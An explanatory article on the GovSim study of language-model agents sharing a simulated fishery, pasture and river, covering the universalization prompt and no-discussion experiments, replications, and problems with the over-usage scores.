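# The universalization and communication experiments in the GovSim study

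## How GovSim works and how a run is scored

In the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, five language-model agents harvest a shared resource that regrows every month unless they take too much of it. Each agent has a role and a memory, chooses how much to harvest, and can speak to the others. They face the same problem as people who share a fishery or pasture: each user gains by taking more, but if all of them do so, the resource runs out. Garrett Hardin named this the tragedy of the commons in 1968, and Elinor Ostrom later described how communities often prevent it by working out their own rules. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim to see whether groups of language models can do the same.

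Two of the GovSim experiments each change one thing about the simulation. In the first, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory about what happens if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The sentence is based on universalization, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. In the second, the researchers stopped the agents from talking. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. The baseline for both is the default condition, in which the agents talk and don't have the added sentence.

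Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and Max Kleiman-Weiner are the study's joint first authors, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Mrinmaya Sachan and Rada Mihalcea are the other three. They posted a preprint in April 2024 that tested 15 models on a single scenario, fishing in a lake. The version published at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, adds two scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river. It also drops Command R+, DBRX and two of Mistral's commercial models, and adds Llama-3, Qwen-110B and GPT-4o. The label "GPT-4" refers to different models in the two versions. The preprint's GPT-4 appears as GPT-4-turbo in the later default results, with identical fishery scores.

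### A month at the lake

A run of the fishery starts with 100 tons of fish, which is also the most the lake can hold. Each of the five agents decides in private how many tons to catch. The simulation then carries out all the choices at once, so no agent gains by moving first. If the agents ask for more fish in total than the lake contains, the simulation hands out the fish ton by ton at random until the lake is empty.

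A moderator in the role of mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. They can propose limits, object to a large catch or make promises, but the simulation doesn't enforce their agreements. After the discussion, the remaining fish double, up to the maximum of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it drops to zero and the run ends. Otherwise a new month begins, up to a limit of 12 months per run.

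The first harvest comes before any discussion, so a group that empties the lake in the first month never talks. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), who reran the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, give this as the main reason many models collapse within a month or two. It can only be part of the explanation, because groups that last the whole year also choose their first harvest without discussion, and they pick an amount the lake can sustain.

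The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic in different settings. In the pasture scenario, five shepherds decide how many sheep to send onto shared grass. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners decide how much to produce, and production uses up clean water.

All five agents in a group run on the same language model. Their design follows the "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023, which are simulated characters whose language model draws on stored written memories. Before each decision, the model receives the rules, the date and a list of the agent's memories, such as the stock at the start of the month and the agent's own last catch. After a discussion, the model writes down anything the agent will need for planning. It then forms more general conclusions from those notes in a separate reflection step.

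All five agents get the same instructions. Piatti and colleagues did not tell them to be cooperative or greedy, because they wanted to observe the model's own tendencies. In the preprint's fishing rules, each ton earns a fisherman $1,000 and his goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". The rules give no final month, which removes an obvious reason to empty the lake at the end. They may not be perfectly neutral, because a long-run goal favors restraint and the one worked example, a catch of 30 tons from a stock of 90, is sustainable.

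### The sustainable share

How much can the agents take without shrinking the stock? Suppose that the lake holds *h* tons at the start of a month and that the group catches *C* tons in all. The *h* − *C* tons left over double to 2(*h* − *C*). The stock does not shrink as long as

2(*h* − *C*) ≥ *h*, which is the same as *C* ≤ *h*/2.

The group can therefore take half of the fish. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of the five agents if they split it equally. This equal portion, one tenth of the current stock, is the sustainable share. The share is 8 tons when the lake holds 80 tons and 4 tons when it holds 40.

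A small excess is enough to empty the lake. If five agents each try to catch 12 tons a month, they take 60 of the lake's 100 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. In the second month they take 60 again, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons but find only 40, and the lake is empty. Each agent's intended catch of 12 tons exceeds the sustainable share by 2 tons in the first month, 4 tons in the second and 8 tons in the third.

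The two versions of the study define the threshold differently. The NeurIPS version defines it as the most the whole group can take in a month without shrinking the stock, which is 50 tons from a full lake. For the fishery, the preprint defines it as each agent's share, which is one tenth of the stock rounded down to a whole ton, or 10 tons from a full lake. Prompts that mention a threshold use the individual figure. The scoring uses both, because one of the measures below compares the group's catch with the group's limit and another compares a single agent's catch with that agent's share.

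### The six measures

Piatti and colleagues score a run on several measures because they think no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests.

- Survival time is the number of months, at most 12, before the resource collapses. A run in which the agents empty the lake at the first harvest counts as one month.
- Survival rate is the percentage of runs that last all 12 months.
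- Total gain is the amount an agent collects over the whole run, averaged over the five agents. Ten tons a month for 12 months gives 120 tons.
- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, the amount it would collect by taking 50 tons every month. It cannot exceed 100%.
- Equality is 100% when all five agents end with the same total, and it falls as their totals diverge. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
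- Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainable share. Harvests of zero do not enter the count.

The agents who catch 12 tons each have a survival time of three months. Together they land 160 tons, or about 32 tons each, which gives an efficiency of roughly 27%. Their over-usage is 100% because every harvest was above the sustainable share. Agents who take 10 tons each month survive for 12 months and land 120 tons each, with 100% efficiency and no over-usage.

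A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. If one agent takes 12 tons from a full lake and the other four take 9 each, the group catches 48 tons and the lake refills completely, yet over-usage for that month is 20%. A group can also survive but score badly on efficiency because it catches too few fish. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), who later used the simulation in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, combined the measures into one weighted score that depends mostly on survival and low over-usage.

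Over-usage is the least reliable of the six measures when a group collapses early. Agents running on Claude-3 Haiku emptied the lake in the first month with almost equal catches. Each must have taken about 20 tons, twice the sustainable share, so their over-usage should be 100%, but the published figure is 35.71%. Curvo and colleagues report 100% for GPT-4o-mini, whose agents behaved the same way. But they also list an average catch of 30 tons per agent for Llama-2-7B in runs that lasted one month, although a full lake holds only 20 tons per agent. For groups that last the year, both teams report over-usage at or near zero. The problem matters mainly for the no-discussion runs, where over-usage is the main measure.

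### Results in the default condition

For the NeurIPS version, the researchers ran each model five times in each scenario, for 15 runs per model. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, although some randomness remained in the hardware and in the companies' services. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
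|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Eleven other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Cooperate or Collapse* reports in its abstract that the highest survival rate was below 54%. That figure refers to GPT-4o, which survived in eight of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude-3 Opus came second with seven, one fewer. Each scenario had five runs, so one run changes a scenario's survival rate by 20 percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little.

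The gap between these models and the rest is much larger. All five Llama models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen-72B, GPT-3.5, Claude-3 Haiku and Claude-3 Sonnet failed to finish a run in any scenario. Most of them did not get past the first harvest. Eight of the 16 models collapsed in the first month of every run in the fishery, as did 11 in each of the other two scenarios.

The fishery was the easiest setting overall. Sixteen of its 80 runs lasted the year, compared with five in the pasture and four in the pollution scenario. The difference was clearest for GPT-4-turbo, which sustained the lake in all five runs but lost the pasture in the second month of all five. Claude-3 Opus, however, did better in the pasture than in the fishery, and all its pollution runs collapsed in the first month. The arithmetic is the same in each scenario, so an inability to calculate the sustainable share cannot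 by itself explain these differences. The way the scenario is described must also affect the choices.

Survival also doesn't measure how much the agents caught. The two models that never let the lake's fish stock collapse differed widely on this. Agents running on GPT-4-turbo caught 109 tons each on average, for an efficiency of 91%. Those running on GPT-4o caught 71 tons, or 59%, a good deal less than they could have.

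Curvo and colleagues found the same pattern in the fishery with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the four Llama models they tried collapsed within two months. GPT-4o was again cautious, with an average catch of 71.3 tons. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year and GPT-4o-mini lasted one month.

All of these scores belong to models from 2024 or earlier, and some small models released later sustain the fishery unaided. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran five groups of agents on Qwen3-32B, after brief training to keep the model to the required output format, and all five groups lasted 12 months. Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama-3-70B, which emptied the lake in the first month of every run. In the same study, groups running on OLMo-3.1-32B, another of the newer small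 models, collapsed about half the time.

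## Telling agents what happens if everyone takes too much

Most groups in the default condition emptied the resource at the first harvest or soon after. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models did not work out what would happen if all five agents acted greedily. A model might decide to catch as many fish as it can without considering that the fish will run out if the other four agents do the same. In the body of the paper, they say only that this may explain the collapses, but in the abstract they present it as a finding.

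To test the idea, the researchers added the universalization prompt to each agent's memory. The prompt already included what would happen if everyone took too much, so the agents did not have to work that out themselves.

In the fishery, the prompt reads "Given the current situation, if everyone fishes more than F tons ...". The simulation replaces F with the current sustainable share, which is 10 tons for a full lake. The sentence appears alongside the agent's other memories whenever the model chooses a catch, including in the first month, before any discussion.

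The sentence correctly describes the lake. If all five agents take 11 tons from a full lake, 45 tons remain, and these double to only 90. But the sentence isn't an order, and it doesn't remove the temptation to take more than the others. If four agents take 9 tons each, the fifth can take 14 and the lake will still refill, so an agent could believe the sentence and exploit the others anyway.

### Results in the three scenarios

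Piatti and colleagues report the prompt's effect on 14 models in each of the three scenarios, or 42 pairs of model and scenario. They left out Claude-3 Opus because of its cost. Their averages exclude two pairs whose groups already survived 12 months without the prompt. In the other 40 pairs, the prompt increased survival time by an average of four months, the amount each agent collected by 29 units, and efficiency by 24 percentage points. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the prompt had no effect (p < 0.001 for each).

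The changes in gain and efficiency are one result. An agent can gain at most 120 units over a year, so 29 extra units amount to 24 extra points of efficiency. The p-values may also be too low, because a t-test assumes independent observations and the same 14 models appear in all three scenarios. But the direction of the effect is clear, because no pair had a shorter average survival time with the prompt than without it.

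The table gives the average survival time in months, first in the default condition and then with the prompt.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.0 → 4.5 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 1.0 → 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
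| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.4 → 10.6 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 2.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
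| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Gains varied widely around the average of four months. Ten of the 40 pairs rose to the full 12 months, eight did not change, and the other 22 improved but did not reach 12 months in every run. The prompt added about 6.0 months in the fishery (excluding the two pairs already at 12), 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario.

Llama-3-70B has the oddest results. Its groups went from surviving one month to surviving 12 in both the fishery and the pollution scenario, yet still destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. The shepherds' flocks also became much less equal in size, with equality falling from 92% to 67%. Perhaps some agents kept to the limit while others ignored it. The pasture prompt may also have confused them, because the phrase "consuming 10 hectares of grass" describes one shepherd's flocks but could be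 read as describing everyone's. But the pollution prompt has a similar phrase and Llama-3-70B's groups still survived 12 months, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

Piatti and colleagues label the results in the GPT-4-turbo row "GPT-4", but they calculate the improvements from GPT-4-turbo's default scores. In the fishery, for example, the agents with the prompt caught 120 tons each, and the reported improvement of 11.2 tons implies a baseline of 108.8 tons. This matches GPT-4-turbo's default score, while GPT-4's agents averaged 32.5 tons. The results are most likely GPT-4-turbo's, in which case the study has no universalization results for the original GPT-4.

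The prompt changed how much the agents caught even where the lake was already safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents used the figure in the prompt as a target as well as a limit. In the fishery, GPT-4o's cautious agents raised their catch from 71 tons each to 117, close to the maximum of 120. GPT-4-turbo's agents reached exactly 120 tons with no over-usage, so each must have caught 10 tons every month.

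### Whether the prompt gives away the answer

The agents might do better only because the sentence gives them the number they need. A fisherman who reads that the lake will shrink if everyone takes more than 10 tons can simply take 10, without thinking any further about what everyone else does. Piatti and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't test the number without mentioning everyone, or the moral question without the number.

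A separate set of tests in the study helps to show which models needed the number. The researchers gave each model four kinds of question outside the simulation, with 150 problems of each kind. For the fishery, each problem described a lake holding *N* tons of fish, with *N* between 10 and 100.

- **Forecast:** If each fisherman catches *M* tons, how much fish will there be next month? The correct answer is 2(*N* − 5*M*), up to the lake's maximum of 100 tons.
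- **Choice:** How many tons would you catch this month? Any amount up to the sustainable share counts as correct.
- **Share, with equal catches:** If all the fishermen catch the same amount, what is the most each can take so that at least *N* tons remain after the fish double?
- **Share, without that assumption:** The question is the same, but the model has to supply the idea of equal catches itself.

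The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, followed by their survival time in the fishery without and with the prompt.

| Model | Forecast | Choice | Share, equal catches | Share, no assumption | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 43 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 52 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
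| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 1.4 → 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16 | 4 | 100 | 76 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 78 | 45 | 94 | 66 | 6.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 53 | 97 | 100 | 12.0 → 12.0 |

The objection fits Claude-3 Haiku well. When asked to calculate the sustainable share, Haiku answered correctly only 9% of the time if the question stated that catches were equal, and 3% if it did not. Yet groups of Haiku agents lasted all 12 months once the share appeared in their memories, and each agent caught 109 tons on average. Haiku could not have worked out such a precise limit by itself, so the prompt must have supplied it.

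Llama-3-70B, by contrast, calculated the share correctly in 100% of the problems that stated the assumption and 76% of those that did not. But it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time, and in the default condition its agents emptied the lake immediately. The model could work out the limit when asked, but evidently did not apply it when deciding how much to fish. For this model, the prompt may have worked as Piatti and colleagues intended, by bringing a consequence to its attention when it made that choice.

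However, only 16% of Llama-3-70B's forecasts were correct, which is some evidence that the models failed to simulate the future. Part of the problem may have been the lake's 100-ton maximum, which affects the forecast but isn't needed to calculate the share.

GPT-3.5's scores come closest to isolating the universalizing step. The two questions about the share differ only in whether they state that everyone catches the same amount. GPT-3.5 answered 61% correctly with that assumption stated and 1% without it, so it could often do the arithmetic but almost never made the assumption on its own. Qwen-72B's score fell less, from 67% to 28%. For models like these, the words "if everyone" might help even without a number. But the tests measure calculation, and a model that calculates the right share may still take more.

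Having the number is not always enough, either. Llama-2-13B had it in all three scenarios, and the resource still collapsed in the first month every time. In the pasture scenario, Claude-3 Haiku got none of the share calculations right, but its survival time rose to 10.4 months with the prompt. Llama-3-70B got 65% to 97% of them right, and its survival time stayed at one month. If the prompt helped only by making up for poor arithmetic, Llama-3-70B should have had the easier task.

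Across all the models, the test scores were closely related to survival in the default condition. Piatti and colleagues measured this with *R*², the proportion of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the scores. It was 0.69 for the forecast, 0.76 for the share with the assumption and 0.82 without it. The choice question had the highest figure, 0.92. This is unsurprising because an agent faces nearly the same question at the first harvest, and a model that takes too much in the test will usually take too much in the game.

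### Replications in the fishery

Curvo and colleagues also tested the prompt when they reran the fishery, the scenario where it had its largest effect in the original study. Their results therefore can't show whether the weaker effects in the other two scenarios replicate.

The effect did hold up in the fishery. With the prompt, survival time rose from two months to 12 for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, from one to 12 for GPT-3.5, and from one to 6.7 for Mistral-7B. The fishery still collapsed in the first month with both Llama-2 models in the replication (7B and 13B). GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the year with or without the prompt, but GPT-4o's agents again caught far more with it, 116 tons each compared with 71.

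The replication also covered four models that the original study did not. DeepSeek-V3 was already at the 12-month limit without the prompt, and its agents were catching 119.4 of a possible 120 tons. The small Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.0 to 7.7 months, with one of three runs lasting the year, and the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 1.3 to 2.3. (Curvo and colleagues describe the two Qwen models differently in their text, where the 7B version gets worse, but these are the figures in their tables.)

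GPT-4o-mini changed the most. In the default condition, its agents emptied the lake in the first month by catching 20 tons each. With the prompt, every group lasted 12 months and every agent caught 120 tons, the most the lake can sustain.

Twenty tons is an odd catch for a greedy agent because it is exactly one fifth of the fish in the lake, the share each of the five fishermen would get if they divided all the fish equally and left none to reproduce. If GPT-4o-mini reasoned this way, it had already considered the other agents but not next month's stock. The universalization prompt covers both.

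### The number or the principle

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to separate the effect of the number in the universalization prompt from that of its moral idea. They reran GovSim with recent small models, including Phi-4 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and confirmed that the prompt improves performance. After further analysis, they attributed the improvement mainly to the number. They also tried prompts based on a wider set of approaches to social reasoning, and those with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical prompts.

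This is more direct evidence than the arithmetic tests, because Silverio et al. changed the prompts. It counts against the claim that the original result shows moral reasoning made the agents cooperate. The word "mainly" means the principle may still have had some effect, and the size of that effect may well differ between a model like Claude-3 Haiku, which could not find the limit, and one like Llama-3-70B, which could.

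A replication by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* also found a difference between models. They wrote universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction and also tried the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. This would make sense if newer models can more often work out the sustainable share themselves.

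The agents' willingness to cooperate still deserves some credit, because knowing the limit helps the group only if its members stay within it, and nothing in the simulation forces them to. In the fishery, only about 2% of Claude-3 Haiku's harvests exceeded the sustainable share once the prompt was added. Haiku may have been inclined to cooperate and lacked only the figure, or it may tend to adopt whatever relevant number appears in its instructions. A prompt with a wrong number, say 15 tons, would help to distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that cared about the lake and checked the arithmetic would refuse to follow it. But Haiku scored poorly on the share questions, so it would probably not have noticed the error.

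Other researchers have treated the prompt in different ways.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) still cites the GovSim result as a case of universalization-based reasoning in language models. Its own method, also called Kant-Q, is a learning algorithm for simple trial-and-error agents, not language models, and these agents have to find out for themselves how much each can sustainably take. Each agent keeps a table estimating how well things will go if everyone takes a given action. It updates an estimate only after a round in which all the agents chose the same action, and it normally picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns what it would want everyone to do using only the state of the game, its own rewards and a signal that the choices matched. In tests in the GovSim fishery, with up to 200 agents, the agents learned to sustain the lake with equal catches.

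An experiment on language models that followed the universalization principle more closely would ask each agent to consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as it planned to catch, and would leave the calculation to the agent. The original fishery may now be too easy for this test. The Qwen3-32B groups that Kumar and colleagues ran in 2026 lasted the full year without any such prompt, so adding one could not increase their survival time.

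## Removing discussion between agents

The second experiment tests whether talking helps the agents conserve the resource. Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase and compared the results with those from the default condition. They used only the four models with default survival rates above 10%: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Each model played all three scenarios, for a total of 12 model-scenario pairs. GPT-4-turbo is again labeled "GPT-4" in the results.

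### What the agents could still know

Removing the discussion might also have removed the mayor's report of each agent's catch. *Cooperate or Collapse* doesn't say whether the agents still learned each other's catches. Neither does *GovSim*, the guide to the study's code by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, though it lists a "no language" setting for each scenario. Curvo and colleagues describe an option that gives each agent the figures separately, so the software could have supplied the catches without a meeting, but the standard setting uses the mayor.

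If removing discussion also hid the figures for each agent's catch, the experiment can't separate the two effects. An agent that expects the group to see its catch may hold back even if nobody comments on it, and the others can't object to a large catch that they don't know about. The agents would still know how much fish the lake held, but this often reveals little. When the lake refills to 100 tons, an agent can tell that the group left at least 50 tons, but not who took the rest.

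The instructions may have changed as well. The default rules tell the agents that they will learn each other's catches and have a chance to negotiate every month. If Piatti and colleagues deleted those sentences, the agents had different instructions even at the first harvest.

One result suggests that the runs without discussion also differed from the default runs in some other way. In the pollution scenario, Claude-3 Opus's groups collapsed in the first month of every default run, but without discussion they lasted 3.8 months on average. The first harvest comes before any discussion, so the lack of discussion can't explain why these groups survived it.

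### Over-usage and survival

Piatti and colleagues' main finding is that over-usage was 22% higher without discussion (p < 0.001). The 22% refers to percentage points. In their appendix tables, average over-usage across the 12 pairs rises from 23.6% of harvests to 45.0%, which is a difference of about 21 points and a relative increase of about 90%.

The table gives each pair's average survival time in months and its over-usage, first with discussion and then without it.

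| Scenario | Model | Months survived | Over-usage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 28.5 → 25.7 |
| Fishery | Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 18.8 → 38.9 |
| Fishery | GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 0.5 → 11.3 |
| Fishery | GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 0.4 → 31.7 |
| Pasture | Qwen-110B | 3.2 → 4.4 | 56.6 → 25.3 |
| Pasture | Claude-3 Opus | 10.2 → 2.3 | 9.9 → 79.2 |
| Pasture | GPT-4-turbo | 2.0 → 2.8 | 35.1 → 73.7 |
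| Pasture | GPT-4o | 6.6 → 4.0 | 24.6 → 57.7 |
| Pollution | Qwen-110B | 3.6 → 3.0 | 55.8 → 53.7 |
| Pollution | Claude-3 Opus | 1.0 → 3.8 | 34.5 → 51.1 |
| Pollution | GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 → 2.8 | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| Pollution | GPT-4o | 9.2 → 2.4 | 7.6 → 54.0 |

Over-usage rose in nine pairs and fell in three, all of them Qwen-110B's.

The other measures changed less. Without discussion, groups survived about one month less (p = 0.109) and their efficiency was 4 points lower (p = 0.398), but both differences could easily be due to chance. Equality fell by 4%, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001), so the agents seem to have divided the resource less evenly.

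The effect of removing discussion also differed by scenario. Mean survival rose from 10.1 to 11.2 months in the fishery, but fell from 5.5 to 3.4 in the pasture and from 4.9 to 3.0 in the pollution scenario. Of the 12 pairs, five survived longer without discussion, five collapsed sooner and two lasted the full year either way. Two large drops, by Claude-3 Opus in the pasture and GPT-4o in the pollution scenario, account for the overall decline. The other ten pairs gained about 0.3 months on average.

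The April 2024 preprint had already found that groups survived about as long without discussion as with it. It covered only the fishery, with GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and the older Qwen-72B. Without discussion, over-usage rose for all three models, from an average of 15% to 41%. The two versions of the paper give identical default scores for GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3 Opus, so the preprint doesn't independently confirm the later result.

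### How over-usage can rise without a collapse

More over-usage does not necessarily shrink the stock, because smaller catches can make up for a large one. If one agent takes 14 tons from a full lake and the other four take 8 each, the remaining 54 tons regrow to 100. The group could repeat this every month and last the year.

GPT-4o's fishery groups must have done something similar, because they all survived for 12 months without discussion even though nearly a third of their harvests were above the sustainable share. The measure also counts an excess of one ton the same as an excess of 20, so it can't show how much harm an agent did.

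### A problem with the over-usage figures

The default over-usage figures are probably too low, judging by Claude-3 Haiku's 35.71% in the fishery, which would exaggerate the effect of removing discussion. The same figure, equal to 5/14, appears in other results where every run ended in the first month. Such a run has only five harvests, so the calculation must have included nine other items.

Those nine were probably the agents' utterances. Curvo and colleagues list a maximum of ten conversation steps in the standard settings, which leaves nine for the agents if the mayor's report takes one. Runs without discussion have no utterances, and their figures are consistent with counting only harvests. For example, GPT-4o's 31.67% in the fishery equals 19 out of 60, and five agents make 60 harvests in a year.

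Correcting this can reverse a result. For Claude-3 Opus in the pollution scenario, the published figures are 34% with discussion and 51% without. But in the runs with discussion, the five factory owners used up all the clean water in the first month, and their equality score is too high for only one or two of them to have taken the excess, so at least three must have exceeded their share. The true figure with discussion is therefore at least 60%.

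Multiplying the default figures by 14/5 roughly corrects the other results. For GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3 Opus together, this raises average over-usage with discussion from 16% to 44%, compared with 48% without discussion. The correction is too large where conversations were short. Qwen-110B's must have been short, because the correction would push two of its figures above 100%. After the correction, removing discussion would still raise GPT-4o's over-usage in the fishery from about 1% to 32%, and Claude-3 Opus's in the pasture from about 28% to 79%. But the average increase could be much smaller than 22 points.

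### Whether discussion is critical

In the fishery runs without discussion, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake every time, and the other two models lasted longer than they had with discussion. In their abstract, Piatti and colleagues call communication "critical" for cooperation, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the pasture and pollution scenarios. Claude-3 Opus's groups sustained the pasture for 10.2 months with discussion and 2.3 without it. In the pollution scenario, removing discussion cut GPT-4o's survival from 9.2 months to 2.4 and GPT-4-turbo's from 5.8 to 2.8. These drops are large, but each is based on only a handful of runs. Discussion seems to have helped some models in some settings, perhaps where they were less able to find a safe level by themselves.

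In their replications of the GovSim study, Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that removed discussion, and Silverio et al. did not include its result among the three claims they tested.

### What the agents talked about

Piatti and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo sort each of the agents' utterances in the default condition into one of eight types: sharing information, identifying a problem, proposing a solution, persuading, seeking consensus, disagreeing, excusing one's behavior and punishing. They combined these into three groups, named information, negotiation and relational. To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on 72% of them.

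Negotiation made up the largest share of the agents' discussion, but the paper gives that share as 62% in one place and 54% in another. In the appendix tables, negotiation averages 62%, information 36%, and relational talk about 1%. Agents hardly ever excused themselves or punished each other.

One exchange in the fishery shows how a group might agree on a limit. The mayor reported four catches of 10 tons and one of 9. John, an agent running on GPT-4-turbo, noted that they were "cutting it close" and suggested a collective limit. Kate agreed and proposed 40 tons a month for the whole group, or 8 tons each, less than the lake could sustain. According to the preprint, most conversations dealt with limits at or below the sustainable level.

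John and Kate's group had caught 49 tons before this exchange, so it was already within the limit of 50. The agents may have negotiated because they were inclined to be careful, and that inclination could have kept their catches low without negotiation. Negotiation made up 66% of utterances in the fishery for both Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B, but the two models responded differently when they could no longer talk. Published over-usage rose by 20 points for Claude-3 Opus and fell by 3 for Qwen-110B.

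Some of the negotiation may have happened too late to affect the outcome. In the pollution scenario, all of Claude-3 Opus's groups collapsed in the first month, but the tables still include their conversations, and more than half of the utterances counted as negotiation. The simulation apparently let the groups finish the month's discussion after they had used up the water.

### A greedy newcomer

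In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues looked more closely at whether talk can change an agent's behavior. They let four agents manage the resource for three months and then added a fifth. They told the newcomer that he wanted to expand his fishing business, was willing to break the rules and did not care whether any fish remained. The other four were locals who cared about their village.

In the fishery, every group survived the year. The newcomer caught a lot of fish at first and then cut back sharply. In one run, the group took 80 tons in the month he arrived, and he caught 40 of them. When the others raised this with him, he admitted he had been "more aggressive" and offered to work out a more balanced plan. Piatti and colleagues suggest that such conversations led him to reduce his catch.

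The state of the lake was another reason. Only 20 tons remained after that harvest, and these would double to 40, so taking another 40 tons would have emptied the lake. A version of the experiment without discussion would have helped separate the two causes, but the study doesn't report one.

Agents in groups with a newcomer still caught less on average than those in GPT-4-turbo's default runs (81 tons each, compared with 109), and equality fell from 98% to 86%. In the other two scenarios, no group with a newcomer lasted the year. Survival time was 4.4 months in the pasture scenario and 3.4 in the pollution scenario, compared with 6.6 and 9.2 months in the default runs listed beside them. Those default figures match GPT-4o's. The newcomer joined after three months, so most of these groups had little time to persuade him.

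### Groups of mixed models

Curvo and colleagues tested influence between agents without instructing any agent to be greedy. They put GPT-4o-mini in the same fishery as models that could sustain it. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents had emptied the lake at the first harvest.

One GPT-4o-mini agent joined four running on DeepSeek-V3. It took 20 tons in the first month, twice as much as each of the others. In the discussion, the DeepSeek-V3 agents asked about its catch and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. GPT-4o-mini took 10 tons the next month, and groups with this combination lasted all 12 months.

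The number suggests that the other agents influenced GPT-4o-mini. The lake held 80 tons by the second month, so GPT-4o-mini would have caught 16 tons if it had kept taking a fifth of the stock. But the influence may not have come from the agents' arguments. The mayor had just announced that everyone else caught 10 tons, and GPT-4o-mini could have copied that figure without any discussion.

This influence had limits. When two of the five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, only one of three runs lasted the year, and average survival was 6.3 months. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake usually collapsed in the first month, before the DeepSeek-V3 agents could say anything.

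A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four running on GPT-4-turbo also reduced its catch after the first discussion, but these groups collapsed after 3.7 months on average. The size of the first harvest may explain why. It takes 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. If all five agents then keep to 10 tons each, which is sustainable only for a full lake, the stock falls to 60 tons, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. To prevent this, the group has to agree on less than 10 tons each until the lake recovers. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger models sometimes took less than usual to prevent a collapse, and the DeepSeek-V3 groups must have done this enough to survive.

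### Later tests of communication and voting

More recently, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Theory of Scene* whether agents can coordinate without talking. They removed communication from GovSim but let the agents see what the others had done in earlier rounds. They compared two ways of prompting the agents to reason. In one, each agent predicts what the others will do and responds accordingly. In the other, each agent works out a fair division of the task from their shared situation and does its part.

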